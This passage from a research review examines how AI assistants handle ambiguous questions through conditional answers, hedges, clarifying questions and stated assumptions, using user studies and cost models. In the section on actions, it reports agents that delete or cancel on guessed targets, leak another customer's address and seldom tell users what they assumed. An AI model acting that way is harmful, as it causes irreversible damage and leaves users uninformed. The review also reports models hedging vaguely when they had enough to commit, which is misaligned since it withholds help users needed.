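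Lee and colleagues also report that contradictions improved comprehension, and several participants said the differences had made them think harder. The evidence for this is fairly weak. Average scores were about the same whether or not the passages agreed, and the benefit appeared only after a statistical adjustment for factors such as how many of the passages were right. It was significant for people who read two passages but not for those who read three. The experiment also used only one question, so the result may depend on it.

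The order of the passages also mattered, as people did worse on the main question if the first passage they saw was wrong. In Bing's panels, by contrast, moving an option one place to the left raised its click rate in 47% to 58% of comparisons, which is close to chance. The likely reason is again length. People can compare five short options at once, but they read long passages one after another, and the first one shapes how they read the rest. Branch order therefore matters most when each branch is a paragraph.

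In a related experiment, reported in *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (2024), participants relied too much on AI explanations that were wrong. They did so less when the AI explained both why a claim might be true and why it might be false, but they did not do significantly better than people who used a search engine. They had to work out which of the two explanations was right. Readers of a conditional answer have an easier task if they already know which film or country they meant, but those who don't understand the conditions face a similar problem.

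### Lists of candidates without conditions

Some researchers have also tested how people use the prediction sets described earlier, typically by asking them to label a picture with the help of the AI's list. *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* (2025) points out that such a set doesn't show which candidates are more credible. This makes it hard to predict how even a rational person would use one, unless that person knows how often each label is right when a particular set appears.

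People who label pictures with the help of an AI's list can also look at the picture, so if the list contains "wolf" and "husky", someone who knows dogs can often choose correctly. A user who asks about *Annie* knows which film they saw, but can't use that knowledge if the list gives only names. Saparina and Lapata give a similar example of a model that lists Greater Moravia, the early Polish state and the Holy Roman Empire without indicating which reading each one answers.

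The conditions in a conditional answer let users pick the right candidate using what they already know, so results from picture labelling carry over only loosely. If prediction sets made people more accurate, short conditional answers might help more, because they are easier to choose from. If the sets slowed people down, perhaps it was because they had to examine each candidate, which users don't need to do if they know what they meant by their question. Also, only one label for a picture is right, so a list of several means that the AI is unsure, whereas an assistant can give a conditional answer with three branches and be sure of all of them.

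### How people react to hedges

*I'm Not Sure, But* (Kim, Liao and colleagues, 2024) reports the most thorough experiment on hedges, in which 404 people answered eight difficult yes-or-no medical questions. One group had no AI help. The other three saw answers from a fictional AI search engine, which were right for four questions and wrong for four. One of these three groups saw no hedges. The other two saw hedges on half of the answers, one group in the first person ("I'm not sure, but it seems...") and the other in impersonal form ("It's not clear, but it seems..."). The hedges were assigned at random, so they appeared on both right and wrong answers.

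| | No hedges | First-person hedges | Impersonal hedges | No AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gave the same answer as the AI | 80.9% | 74.8% | 77.6% | 58.4% |
| Answered correctly | 63.9% | 72.8% | 67.9% | 74.2% |

These percentages are estimates adjusted for differences between people and questions. The "No AI" group never saw the AI's answers, so its 58.4% is how often people would have reached the same answer anyway.

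First-person hedges clearly helped, while the effect of impersonal ones could be due to chance. The benefit came mostly from questions the AI got wrong. People who saw first-person hedges got 43.6% of these questions right when the AI's answer had no hedge and 52.0% when it did. When the AI was right, a hedge lowered their accuracy slightly, from 92.2% to 89.2%. Even with hedges, people did much worse on the questions the AI got wrong than the group without AI, which got 64.7% of them right.

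The AI in this experiment was wrong half the time, far more often than current assistants are. If a more accurate assistant hedged at random, its hedges would prevent fewer errors and cast doubt on more correct answers.

Hedges also made people in the first-person group more likely to check for themselves, with 34% reporting their own internet search when the answer had a hedge, compared with 23% when it didn't. These searches are probably how hedges helped, because people who checked could discover that the answer was wrong.

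Checking an answer is much less useful when the question is underspecified. In the earlier *Annie* example, a user who meant the 1982 film can look up Wallis and find that she did play Annie. The extra caution that helped people in Kim and colleagues' experiment would then make this user more confident in the wrong answer.

When Kim and colleagues asked participants why the AI had expressed uncertainty, 102 of the 186 who had seen hedges thought it was unable to answer the question, for example because it had found conflicting information or none at all. Ten thought the question was inherently hard. These were reasonable guesses, since the medical questions weren't ambiguous. But if people generally interpret a hedge as doubt about the facts, they will look for the wrong problem when an assistant hedges because the question is ambiguous.

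The exact words make a large difference. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) measured how often people relied on an answer depending on the phrase that introduced it:

| Phrase | Relied on the answer |
|---|---|
| "I'm not sure, maybe it's" | 4% |
| "While there is some uncertainty, I would guess" | 16% |
| "I'm pretty sure it's" | 52% |
| "I'm fairly sure it's" | 68% |
| "I am certain it's" | 96% |

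The 4% looks very different from the 73% of people in Kim and colleagues' study who agreed with an answer that had a first-person hedge, but agreeing with an answer isn't the same as relying on it. Many of those people would have reached the same answer without the AI, and others had checked it first.

If these reactions carry over to conditional answers, using words such as "maybe" in a branch that the assistant is sure of could lead people to reject a correct answer. An example is "If you mean the 1982 film, maybe it's Aileen Quinn." The word "if" might have a similar effect on some readers, since it also signals that something is unsettled, but none of these experiments tested that. "In the 1982 film, Aileen Quinn" avoids both risks because it contains no hedge and no "if".

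### Longer answers and partial doubt

Conditional answers are usually longer than single answers, and length can affect how much people trust a reply. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) examines the gap between a model's confidence and the confidence of people who read its answers. In experiments with multiple-choice and short-answer questions, people generally overestimated how accurate the answers were, and longer explanations made this worse.

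Steyvers calls this difference the "calibration gap", according to his university, UC Irvine (2025). He also describes a "discrimination gap", the difference between how well people and models can tell right answers from wrong ones. Both gaps shrank when the explanations' wording matched the model's actual confidence.

The extra length of a conditional answer comes from additional answers rather than more support for the same one, but readers may not make that distinction. In the earlier example, covering all three *Annie* films instead of one raised the chance of a false statement from 10% to 27%. If people trust the longer reply more, their confidence rises along with the risk that it contains an error.

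One remedy is to hedge only the branch that is in doubt, such as the one about Alicia Morton in the earlier example. Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026) tested something similar in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*. They gave 192 people eight difficult medical questions with AI answers, half of which were wrong. A control group saw only the answers. The other groups also saw the AI's uncertainty, shown as either a single score for the whole answer, a diagram with a score for each step of the reasoning, or red shading on individual words.

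More detail didn't make people more careful. Shading individual words made them agree with the AI more often. The other two displays didn't increase agreement, but they made people less confident in their final answers. People who saw scores for each step also did fewer internet searches and checked fewer of the links provided, apparently because they relied on the scores. None of the displays reliably improved accuracy, perhaps because the questions were so hard.

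Shading may have had its effect because the unshaded words looked safe by comparison. A hedge on Alicia Morton's branch might likewise make people trust the other two names more. That helps if the assistant is more reliable about the other two films, but makes the problem worse if it is just as likely to be wrong about them. The effect may not occur at all, since a sentence with one hedge is very different from a paragraph with red shading. Until someone tests it, developers should at least check that an assistant's unhedged branches are right more often than its hedged ones.

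## Branching in long reports, code and actions

Someone can check an AI agent's answer carefully and still miss the assumption behind it. *Agentic Path Maps* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Reif and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with an invented case. A teacher asks an agent what aquarium tickets cost for 50 children and six adults. The teacher reviews the agent's steps, and the agent buys the tickets. On the day of the visit, the school owes a surcharge because the agent had assumed that every child lived in the state.

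A conditional answer would have worked for quoting the price, with one figure for residents and another for everyone else, but not for buying the tickets, since nobody wants both sets.

### What a second branch costs

The earlier model included only the effort of reading an extra branch, because an assistant can name another actress with almost no effort. In longer work, producing the extra branch also takes effort.

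| Output | Producing a second branch | Reading it | Can the user have both? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name or date | Almost free | Seconds | Yes |
| Figure from a database | One more query | Seconds | Yes |
| Research report | Up to another full run of searches | Many minutes | Yes, but most users need only one |
| Code change | Up to another full run, plus testing | A second review | As drafts, but the project usually keeps one |
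| Action | Often impossible | Not applicable | Usually not |

If *g* is the cost of producing a branch, the branch is worth adding when

p_k · W > r + g

*Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (Gulati, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that builds a quarterly report on calendar quarters when the user meant fiscal ones. Suppose that 70% of users mean calendar quarters and 30% fiscal. Suppose also that a wrong report means a loss of 20 units for the user, and that a second full report adds a loss of 4 to produce and 8 to read. The second report is worthwhile only if the probability that the user meant its type of quarter is above (4 + 8)/20, or 60%, and the less likely of two interpretations can't exceed 50%. Asking a question, at a loss of 4, is still better than producing only the calendar-quarter report, which has an expected loss of 0.3 × 20 = 6.

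The agent can avoid most of this extra work by naming the possible readings before it starts, so that the user can choose one, instead of doing the work under each reading and delivering all the results. Two readings often share most of the work, though. If the two quarterly reports would differ in only one table, the agent can write one report with both versions of that table.

### A well-cited answer to the wrong question

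Deep research agents run many searches, read what they find and write a long report with citations. Wen, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *How Specific Do I Need to Be?*, studied what happens when the request leaves something out. They first collected two weeks of conversations from three junior researchers, who reworded their questions until they got a satisfactory report. In 176 cases, the final question contained information that the first one lacked:

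- 45% had lacked scope, such as a period, place or population.
- 37% had lacked a precise technical term.
- 33% had lacked a preference about the answer, such as which criteria to compare.

Some questions lacked more than one kind of information. The percentages cover only questions that had already failed once, so they don't show how often researchers leave this information out in general.

Wen and colleagues then used a language model to remove the same kinds of information from the questions in three benchmarks. They gave the original and shortened questions to three agents: DR Tulu and Tongyi DeepResearch, which are fairly small models trained for this work, and GPT-5.4 with DR Tulu's search tools. Another model scored how well each report met the needs expressed in the original question. The table shows the average scores, from 0 to 1, for the original questions and for versions with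 all three kinds of information removed.

| Benchmark | DR Tulu | GPT-5.4 with tools | Tongyi DeepResearch |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResearchQA | 0.79 → 0.29 | 0.61 → 0.22 | 0.84 → 0.33 |
| ScholarQA-Bench | 0.48 → 0.31 | 0.52 → 0.38 | 0.44 → 0.21 |
| DeepResearch Bench | 0.46 → 0.26 | 0.39 → 0.21 | 0.43 → 0.26 |

These drops overstate the usual harm, because only 21% of the researchers' own first attempts lacked more than one kind of information. But removing only the scope still significantly lowered the score in seven of the nine combinations of agent and benchmark, as did replacing technical terms with vague ones. Removing only the preferences did so in four.

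Citation precision, the share of cited documents that support the claims they accompany, hardly changed. With all the details removed, it went from an already low 50.5% to 50.9% for DR Tulu and from 70.9% to 68.8% for GPT-5.4, and neither change was statistically significant. Only two of the benchmarks allowed this test, and Tongyi couldn't be included because its reports have no explicit citations.

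One question was about using nebulized tranexamic acid, an inhaled drug, to manage bleeding after a tonsillectomy. When the question didn't mention the tonsillectomy, DR Tulu's report shifted toward bleeding in the lungs, and its score fell from 0.83 to 0.42. Checking citations can't reveal this kind of mistake, because it involves comparing claims with the cited documents, not with the user's question. A doctor who checks the references may find that they support every sentence and become more confident in a report about the wrong patients.

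More searching didn't solve the problem, because the agents couldn't learn from documents that this particular user meant tonsillectomies. With everything removed, they changed topic more often, narrowed their searches less and found more new documents, but they didn't make more use of those documents in later searches. Fewer of their search terms came from the user's question, and more had no visible source, which suggests that the agents were filling the gaps from their training.

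Covering several readings didn't always help either. When "a fungus" replaced the species name *Duddingtonia flagrans*, DR Tulu's report covered two interpretations of "trapping nets", one of them about an unrelated group of fungi. Its score fell from 0.75 to 0.25. Covering an unintended reading in a long report leaves less space for the one the user needed.

### Whether stating an assumption makes a report worse

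In 48% to 93% of runs with everything removed, depending on the agent and benchmark, the agents showed no sign of noticing that anything was missing. GPT-5.4 asked for clarification in 13% to 18% of runs, and the other two agents did so in 2% or fewer. In the remaining runs, the agents stated an assumption and carried on.

For three of the four kinds of shortened question, reports with stated assumptions lost more quality than reports whose agents didn't notice that anything was missing. Wen and colleagues suggest that the agents may have noticed the harder cases, while the gaps they missed were mild enough for a guess to work. If so, the difficulty of the questions would explain both the stated assumptions and the lower scores.

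The runs also came from different mixtures of questions. DeepResearch Bench accounted for only 11% of the questions DR Tulu received with everything removed, but about a third of its runs with a stated assumption. The comparison pools all three agents and benchmarks, so it doesn't show that stating an assumption does harm.

A randomized experiment could test whether instructing an agent to write down its assumptions before searching changes its scores. The same agent would answer the same shortened questions twice, once with the instruction and once without, so any consistent difference in the scores would come from the instruction.

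Even that wouldn't show whether users notice a wrong assumption. A second experiment could take reports, add or delete the sentence stating the assumption, and give them to people who know the original need. The researchers would record how many readers notice the mismatch, how long they take, and how good the report is after one correction. Wen and colleagues scored only the first report, so a clearly labelled wrong assumption earned no credit for being easy to correct.

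### Coding agents that ask or proceed

Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Ambig-SWE*, ran a similar test on coding agents. They had GPT-4o shorten 500 real problem reports from Python projects until important details were missing. The agents worked in three settings: with the full report, with the short version and no chance to ask questions, and with the short version and an instruction to question a simulated user who had the full report. The projects' own tests determined whether the fix worked.

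Asking questions improved performance by up to 74% over working from the short version. Claude Sonnet 4 recovered the most, reaching 89% of the performance it had with the full report, compared with 54% for Llama 3.1 70B. The simulated user was unusually helpful, since it also knew which files needed changing. Asking also lengthened Claude Sonnet 4's average run from 65 steps to 75.

When asking questions was optional, most models were bad at judging when to ask. With a neutral instruction, Claude Sonnet 4 failed to ask about 44% of the shortened reports. When the prompt stressed that asking was critical to success, this fell to 18%, and the model asked needlessly about only 3% of the full reports. Qwen 3 Coder never asked under any prompt. When strongly encouraged to ask, Llama asked about nearly all reports, including 93% of the full ones.

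All these models are now old, but the Claude Sonnet models' approach is still useful. They explored the code first and asked only about what they couldn't find there. Claude Sonnet 4 obtained about as much information as Qwen while asking fewer questions, an average of 4.0 compared with 6.0. An agent can likewise check the project's files before offering branches, since they may already rule out some readings.

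The timing of a question matters too. Gulati and colleagues removed a detail from each task and supplied it at a fixed point in the agent's run. The table shows how often at least one of three attempts succeeded on tasks where the missing detail was the goal.

| Tasks | Never supplied | At 10% of the run | 30% | 50% | 70% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short tasks using online tools | 40% | 78% | 50% | 44% | 39% | 39% |
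| Code repair | 46% | 86% | 81% | 67% | 81% | 71% |

For the short tasks, learning the goal helped little after the first tenth of the run. For code repair, it helped even near the end, which contradicts the paper's summary claim that a clarification after the midpoint is worse than none. Each row of figures comes from only about 20 pairings of model and task, and a third set of tasks showed no clear effect of timing. Still, late answers waste work, and the models tended to ask late. When GPT-5.2 could ask freely, it asked in 52% of sessions, on average 43% of the way through. Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked in 23%, about halfway through, and Gemini 3 Flash never asked.

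### Alternatives on the plan and in the finished work

Several systems show users the choices before doing the work. The spreadsheet agent in *Auditing and Controlling AI Agent Actions in Spreadsheets* (2026) lists its planned actions along with decisions the user may want to change, such as how to handle missing values. *Decision-Oriented Programming with Aporia* (2026) presents software design choices as questions with options, and links each decision to a specification the user can check the code against. Many coding tools have a "plan mode", which *VibeJam* (2026) describes as revising a specification with the AI before an agent carries it out.

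Most commercial research agents offer less control. Participants in *InterDeepResearch* (2026) had to wait for the whole report before correcting it, and each correction started another long run. *IntentRL* (2026), which is unrelated to Saparina and Lapata's model of the same name, trains an agent to ask about the user's intent before the research starts. Asking first consistently improved the reports, even when the user's question was already fairly complete.

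A branched plan can be very short. For the question about tranexamic acid, it might be:

> I can cover bleeding after tonsil surgery, bleeding from the lungs, or both. I'll cover tonsil surgery unless you choose something else.

If the user doesn't understand the options, the agent may have to do some of the work before the user can choose. Completing the work for each option makes sense when the results take little effort to produce, such as the two rental prices in the earlier database example. This is getting easier for code too. One developer quoted in *How developers split roles among them and a coding agent* (2026) had tried three implementations of the same thing in a day, though someone still has to compare the versions.

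Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues measured the effect of such comparisons with 48 people who knew some statistics. Each person judged two questions, such as whether having children affects the rate of extramarital affairs. For one question, they saw a single AI analysis, and for the other, three or nine analyses based on different reasonable choices. The researchers measured how far people moved from their first opinion toward an extreme result, on a scale from 0 (not at all) to 1 (all the way). Seeing alternatives reduced this shift by 0.28. It also added 138 seconds of reading, and people found the task more mentally demanding.

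The benefit is probably smaller in ordinary use, because the single analysis was always the most extreme of the nine. The study also had no answer that was right for a particular person, so it doesn't show whether people can pick the branch that fits their own needs. People seem to seldom think of alternatives unprompted, since only six named a specific one when asked what they would try next. Nine analyses had no clear advantage over three, so three is a sensible limit for results of this size.

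### Actions that can't be taken both ways

*Revisable by Design* (2026) points out that an agent can discard a plan completely but can only partly undo its changes to the outside world. A wrong guess about an action is therefore much worse than a wrong guess in a report.

*Coding Agents Are Guessing* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gave agents routine maintenance requests, such as deleting old branches of a project, and varied how clearly each request identified its target. When agents acted, they did exactly the right thing in 67.9% of runs with a uniquely named target and 8.6% with the vaguest references. They were almost as likely to act when a mistake could spread through a shared system (64.0% of runs) as when it would be contained (65.5%). The models were mostly small, and the researchers had turned off requests for confirmation, so these rates don't predict how often accidents happen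 in practice.

The newest models are more careful, but only when something alerts them to an ambiguity. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *What LLM Agents See and What Users Say*, asked agents to do things such as cancel a flight reservation for a named person when two reservations matched. If the search showed one reservation but reported a total of two, 36 earlier agents cancelled in 54% of runs on average. Claude Opus 5.5 and two GPT-6 models never did. But when the search returned one reservation and gave no hint of another, the new models had no second case to branch on, and they acted at least 93% of the time.

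Listing the options can do harm. In a simulated shop, Zhao and colleagues added a second customer with the same name and postcode. When the search returned only the wrong customer, earlier agents changed that person's account in about a quarter of conversations. Returning both customers reduced these errors but often led agents to reveal one customer's details to the other. Even with the house numbers partly hidden, agents named the other customer's street in nearly two thirds of the relevant conversations, typically while asking which address was right. The best design asked for the street and returned an account only if the street matched. This prevented both problems for truthful users who knew their address, and the agents completed as many tasks as they did without the second customer. For private records, an open question is therefore safer than a list of branches.

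If a system asks before every action, users may start approving requests automatically, a risk OpenAI warns about. Ji and colleagues cite Anthropic's figure that users of its coding agent approve 93% of such requests. Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, instead sort tools into five levels by whether a mistake can be reversed. In recorded runs, their system stopped the relevant action in all 29 attacks it could trace and added only nine requests for approval across 1,209 harmless runs. A general "undo" label isn't enough, because whether a change is reversible can depend on someone having saved the earlier state.

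### A working rule

Before starting a report, an agent should search for anything that would show which interpretation of the request is intended. It should then write a plan of a few lines listing the remaining choices that would substantially change the result, and wait for an answer if a wrong guess would waste a long run. The finished report should state its scope at the top and branch only in the parts that differ between interpretations.

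The same applies to code, once the agent has looked through the project. Two finished versions are worth building when both are small and the user can judge them by trying them.

If an action is easy to undo, the agent can act on the most likely reading of the request, as long as it immediately tells the user what it assumed and how to reverse the change. The requirement to tell the user needs to be enforced. When Zhao and colleagues gave 13 earlier agents a way to undo their actions, 12 acted even though a count showed a second match, and 11 of those 12 told the user in at most half of the runs.

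An agent should take an irreversible action only when a lookup or the user's answer leaves only one reading, or when the user knows about the doubt and has approved the action anyway. Zhao and colleagues would require this however unlikely the other reading is. Under the cost model, the agent could also proceed when the chance of error times the harm is smaller than the burden of asking. That exception will almost never apply to deleting a database or cancelling someone else's flight.

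## Testing whether the work has shifted to the user

A conditional answer can be correct in every branch and still leave the user to work out which branch applies. Suppose someone asks a government assistant "Can I claim the grant?" and gets four accurate branches about residence, income and dates. They asked because they couldn't tell how the rules applied to them, and they still can't. If they follow the wrong branch and lose money, the developer can point out that the right one was in the reply, so the branches protect the developer from blame more than they help the user.

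Models sometimes stay vague when they have enough information to commit. In *MedRoundsQA* (2026), annotators examined 943 medical consultations in which older models had failed to reach the right diagnosis. In 40% of them, the model hedged or gave generic advice about tests, although the conversation had already produced enough evidence to commit. The sample included only failed consultations, so the figure doesn't show how common this is overall. Generic advice is also different from a conditional answer.

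Dutta and colleagues build a version of the objection into their scoring. They score a reply with several answers as if the model had given one answer per turn, and count each answer as a separate assumption.

Answering "Who played Annie?" with the actress for each film seems to leave the user little work. Someone who has just watched the 1982 film can pick out Aileen Quinn's name in a second or two, while the assistant has no way of knowing which film they watched. If the assistant names only one actress, users who meant another film have to notice the mistake and ask again, with less to go on than a conditional answer would have given them.

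The dispute is therefore about whether the user can tell which branch applies. That is easy for the *Annie* films but hard for the episode count that depends on the OVA. The grant applicant falls in between, because they may have to look up the date they moved. This takes work, but only they can do it unless the assistant has access to their records.

### How many wrong choices cancel the benefit

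In the earlier example where 60% of users meant the 2014 film, committing cost 4 units on average and three branches cost 2, with a cost of 10 for a wrong answer. The figure for branches assumed that every user chose the right one. If users choose the wrong branch with probability *s*, the cost of branching becomes

2 + 10s

This reaches 4 when *s* is 0.2. If more than one user in five picks the wrong branch, committing is better.

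*Conformal Prediction for Long-Tailed Classification* (2025) uses two simplified kinds of user: an expert who always recognizes the right option if the list contains it, and a guesser who picks at random. The table adds users between these two. The loss from committing is 4 in every case.

| How the user chooses | Wrong choices (*s*) | Cost of three branches |
|---|---|---|
| Always recognizes the right branch | 0% | 2 |
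| Makes an occasional mistake | 10% | 3 |
| Reaches the break-even point | 20% | 4 |
| Always takes the first branch | 40% | 6 |
| Picks at random | 67% | 8.7 |

A user who always takes the first branch gets the same answer the assistant would have given by committing to one interpretation, but reads two more branches unnecessarily.

Higher stakes raise the break-even point, but only up to a limit. If a wrong answer costs *W*, committing costs 0.4W and branching costs 2 + sW, so the two are equal when

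s = 0.4 − 2/W

With a *W* of 100, the break-even point is 38%. It can never exceed 40%, because committing gives the wrong answer 40% of the time. Serious consequences therefore don't justify branches that most users can't tell apart.

Clarifying questions have the same weakness if they use the same conditions. Answering "Do you want the count with or without the OVA?" requires as much knowledge as choosing between the two branches. With the earlier burden of 3 for a question, asking has a total burden of 3 + 10s, always one unit more than branching. A question helps only if answering it is easier than choosing between the branches. "When did you move here?" is easier to answer than "Do you meet the residence requirement?", and the assistant can then apply the rule itself.

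*Choose, Don't Label* (Barnaby, Ding and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence of how often people choose wrongly. In the study, 18 computer science students chose what a program should do from a short list of options, such as returning one row per user or one row per original record. The students had a description of the task, so they knew the goal, and they chose correctly 88.5% of the time. At an error rate of 11.5%, three branches would cost 3.15, which is still better than committing. But accuracy varied from 93.8% for tables to 77.8% for JSON, a format for nested data. At the JSON error rate, branching would cost 4.22 and committing would be slightly better.

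Those students had programming experience, so other people would probably do worse on the same tasks. They also took an average of 48 seconds per question, far longer than it takes to find a film in a list of three. But choosing between described behaviours was still an easier way to state what they wanted than working out the correct output for a specific example, which they did correctly only 64.1% of the time.

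Unnecessary options may also cause mistakes. In *Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making*, Cresswell, Sui and colleagues (2024) asked people to classify photographs, the emotions in online comments and the names in sentences. Some participants always saw the model's three most likely labels. Others saw a list that was longer when the model was less certain and averaged 1.7 to 2.5 labels, depending on the task. The two kinds of list contained the right label about equally often, but people with the variable lists were more accurate on all three tasks. If the same is true of conditional answers, dropping an unlikely branch reduces mistakes as well as reading time, and the cost model underestimates the harm of over-branching.

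### A trial with several medical suggestions

The best-known evidence for the objection comes from Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*. They gave 1,298 people in the UK everyday medical scenarios, such as a sudden severe headache. Participants had to decide which health service they needed, from self-care to an ambulance, and name the medical conditions behind their choice. Three doctors had agreed on the right service for each of the ten scenarios, and four others had listed the relevant conditions.

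The researchers randomly assigned participants to use GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or whatever they would normally use at home, which was mostly a search engine or a trusted health website. Each person completed up to two scenarios, for 600 responses per group. The researchers also gave the full scenarios directly to the models.

| Who named at least one relevant condition | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
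|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone, with the full scenario | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| Model, in conversation with a participant | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
| Participant, in the final answer | Under 34.5% | Under 34.5% | Under 34.5% |

The group without an assigned model had 1.76 times the odds of naming a relevant condition as the people using models. The groups did about equally well at choosing the right service. Participants with models chose it in fewer than 44.2% of cases, while the models alone averaged 56.3%.

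The drop between the first two rows came partly from missing details. In 16 of 30 conversations that the researchers read closely, the participant's first message left out information the model needed, and the participant mentioned more symptoms later in only 7 of those. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) argues that tests should focus more on this stage, before the assistant gives any advice. Doctors deal with the problem by taking a history. In one classic study the paper cites, the diagnosis doctors made after reading the referral letter and taking a history matched the final one for 66 of 80 patients.

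The second drop is more relevant to conditional answers. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34.0% were right. Participants then listed an average of 1.33 conditions, of which 38.7% were right, so they did little better than picking from the suggestions at random. Even if every correct final answer came from a conversation in which the model had named a relevant condition, participants kept a correct suggestion in only about half of those conversations, far short of the four in five needed to break even.

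This result doesn't transfer well to questions such as "Who played Annie?" The suggestions were competing explanations for the same symptoms, and about two thirds of them were wrong, whereas every branch of a good conditional answer is right under its own condition. Patients also can't tell which illness they have just by thinking about it. *What's the Difference?* (2026) similarly notes that people without medical training have few independent grounds for checking a system's suggestions when they diagnose themselves.

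The trial had other limits. It used models from 2024, and the participants read about invented patients. No group received a deliberately branched answer, so the trial doesn't compare branching with committing to one answer.

A conditional answer can shift the work to the user if it depends on a condition the user can't determine. For example, "If it's a migraine, rest in a dark room. If it's bleeding around the brain, call an ambulance" gives sensible advice for each case, but the user can't tell which case applies. "If the headache came on suddenly and is the worst you've ever had, call an ambulance" uses symptoms that the user can recognize.

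The assistant can also ask about the symptoms before answering. *SymptomAI* (Breda, Yousif and colleagues, 2026) randomly assigned 13,917 users of a fitness app to five versions of a medical assistant. Four versions questioned the user before giving a final list of possible diagnoses, and the fifth let the user guide the conversation. Among people who reported a clinician's diagnosis, accuracy averaged about 28% higher with the versions that asked questions. A list counted as correct if any of its top five suggestions matched the diagnosis, so the study supports asking about symptoms but doesn't show that users could pick the right diagnosis from the list.

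*Asking What Matters* (2026) found that in software tasks, as the number of questions grew, users could answer a smaller share of them and the success rate levelled off.

### A test with real users

The missing test of conditional answers needs real participants, because simulated users can make very different choices. When Bean and colleagues repeated their trial with a language model playing the patient, the simulated patients named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, nearly twice as often as real participants. The simulated patients' scores on individual scenarios were also unrelated to the real participants' scores.

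The test could work as follows:

1. **Give each participant a known goal.** A short story can establish which reading the participant has in mind without using the words of the condition. For *Annie*, it might describe a film the participant's mother saw at the cinema as a girl in the early 1980s. The readings should appear about as often as real users mean them.

2. **Measure expertise first.** A few questions about the topic can separate people who know it well from those who don't. Random assignment within each level then keeps the groups comparable.

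3. **Assign each participant to one kind of reply.** The four groups get committing, a stated assumption, a conditional answer or a clarifying question. The facts and writing style should be the same throughout, and everyone should be able to ask follow-up questions. Otherwise only the last group would have a chance to correct a misunderstanding.

4. **Ask for a decision.** Participants might write down a name, choose a ticket or say whether they would apply for a grant. Ratings of the reply are a poor substitute. In a randomized study of an assistant that helped 802 people prepare for medical appointments, Tan, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *A prospective randomized study of patient-centered AI for clinical visit preparation*, found no significant correlation between clinicians' and participants' ratings.

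5. **Try the questions on a small group.** If almost everyone gets a question right whatever the reply, it can't reveal a difference. Zheng and colleagues ran a pilot with 21 people, of whom six spotted a broken requirement and only one spotted a factual error. They left factual errors out of the main experiment for this reason.

The test set should include questions whose answers depend on conditions most people know, questions whose answers depend on conditions many won't understand, and questions with only one plausible reading. The last kind shows how much unnecessary branches worsen an answer.

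| Measure | How to calculate it |
|---|---|
| Correct final decisions | Share of decisions that fit the participant's goal, after any follow-ups |
| Wrong-branch choices | Share of decisions that follow another branch although the reply contained the right one |
| Time | Seconds from the first reply to the decision, including follow-ups |
| Confidence when wrong | Average confidence in wrong decisions, from 0 to 100, and the share rated above 80 |
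| Results by expertise | Each of the other measures, calculated separately for people who know the topic and people who don't |

Asking participants afterwards whether they noticed a problem is also useful, but it can't replace recording what they decided. In Zheng and colleagues' experiment, participants accepted the faulty paragraph in 24% of the cases where they later said they had noticed the error.

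If users take longer with conditional answers and make no more correct decisions than they do with answers that commit to one interpretation, the objection is right for those questions. If only experts benefit, the conditions probably need rewriting. An average over all users could hide that result, because large gains for experts might outweigh losses for beginners.

### How many people the test needs

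A rough formula for the number of decisions needed in each group is

n = 16 × p(1 − p) / d²

Here *p* is the average share of correct decisions in the two groups, and *d* is the smallest difference worth detecting. The formula gives an 80% chance of detecting a difference of *d* at the usual 5% significance level.

Suppose the developer wants to detect an increase in correct decisions from 70% with committed answers to 80% with conditional answers. Then *p* is 0.75 and *d* is 0.10, so each group needs 16 × 0.1875 / 0.01 = 300 decisions, or 1,200 across four groups.

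Each participant can make several decisions, but six decisions from one person provide less information than six from different people, because a careful person will tend to do well on all of them. If the correlation between one person's decisions is 0.2, the required number of decisions doubles, since 1 + (6 − 1) × 0.2 = 2. Each group then needs 600 decisions from 100 people, or 400 people in total. Testing whether the improvement differs by 10 points between experts and beginners would take roughly four times as many people.

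The same 600 decisions would give a margin of error of about 4.5 percentage points for *s*. An observed rate of 18% would therefore leave it unclear whether wrong choices cancel the benefit, while 12% would be clearly below the break-even point.

Small samples can easily miss a real effect. Reliably detecting the gap in error reporting in Zheng and colleagues' experiment (38% against 30%) would require about 560 faulty replies in each group, even before allowing for repeated decisions by the same person. The experiment had 180, so the lack of a significant difference is weak evidence that clarifying questions did no harm.

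### Signs in logs and transcripts

Once an assistant is in use, its logs can show where people struggle with the branches. The table lists some signs to look for.

| What happens after the reply | Likely problem | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| The user repeats the original question | No branch seemed to answer it | Start with the most likely answer, in the words of the question |
| The user asks "So which one applies to me?" | The user can't judge the condition | Ask for a fact the user knows, then give one answer |
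| The user asks what a condition means | The condition uses an unfamiliar term | Replace the term with something the user can check |
| The user writes "No, I meant..." and names a new reading | The assistant missed a reading | Answer it now and improve detection |
| The user writes "No, I meant..." and names a reading already covered | The branch was hard to find | Shorten the reply or put each condition first |
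| The user asks for a simpler or shorter version | The reply has too many branches or too much detail | Drop unlikely branches and merge those with the same answer |
| The user supplies the missing detail and gets branches again | The assistant ignored the new information | Give only the answer that now applies |
| The user responds to a clarifying question by repeating the request | The question was irrelevant or too hard | Give the best guess and state the assumption |
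| The user follows a branch that conflicts with facts given earlier | The user chose the wrong branch | Point out the conflict and use those facts to choose |
| Almost all users pick the same branch | The other branches are rarely needed | Make that branch the default and mention the others briefly |

Real transcripts contain many of these messages. *From Retrieval to Synthesis* (2026) quotes students telling ChatGPT "write that in simpler words" and "no i mean without using boolean". The second could be a correction or a new requirement, so a reviewer needs to read the reply before it to decide what went wrong.

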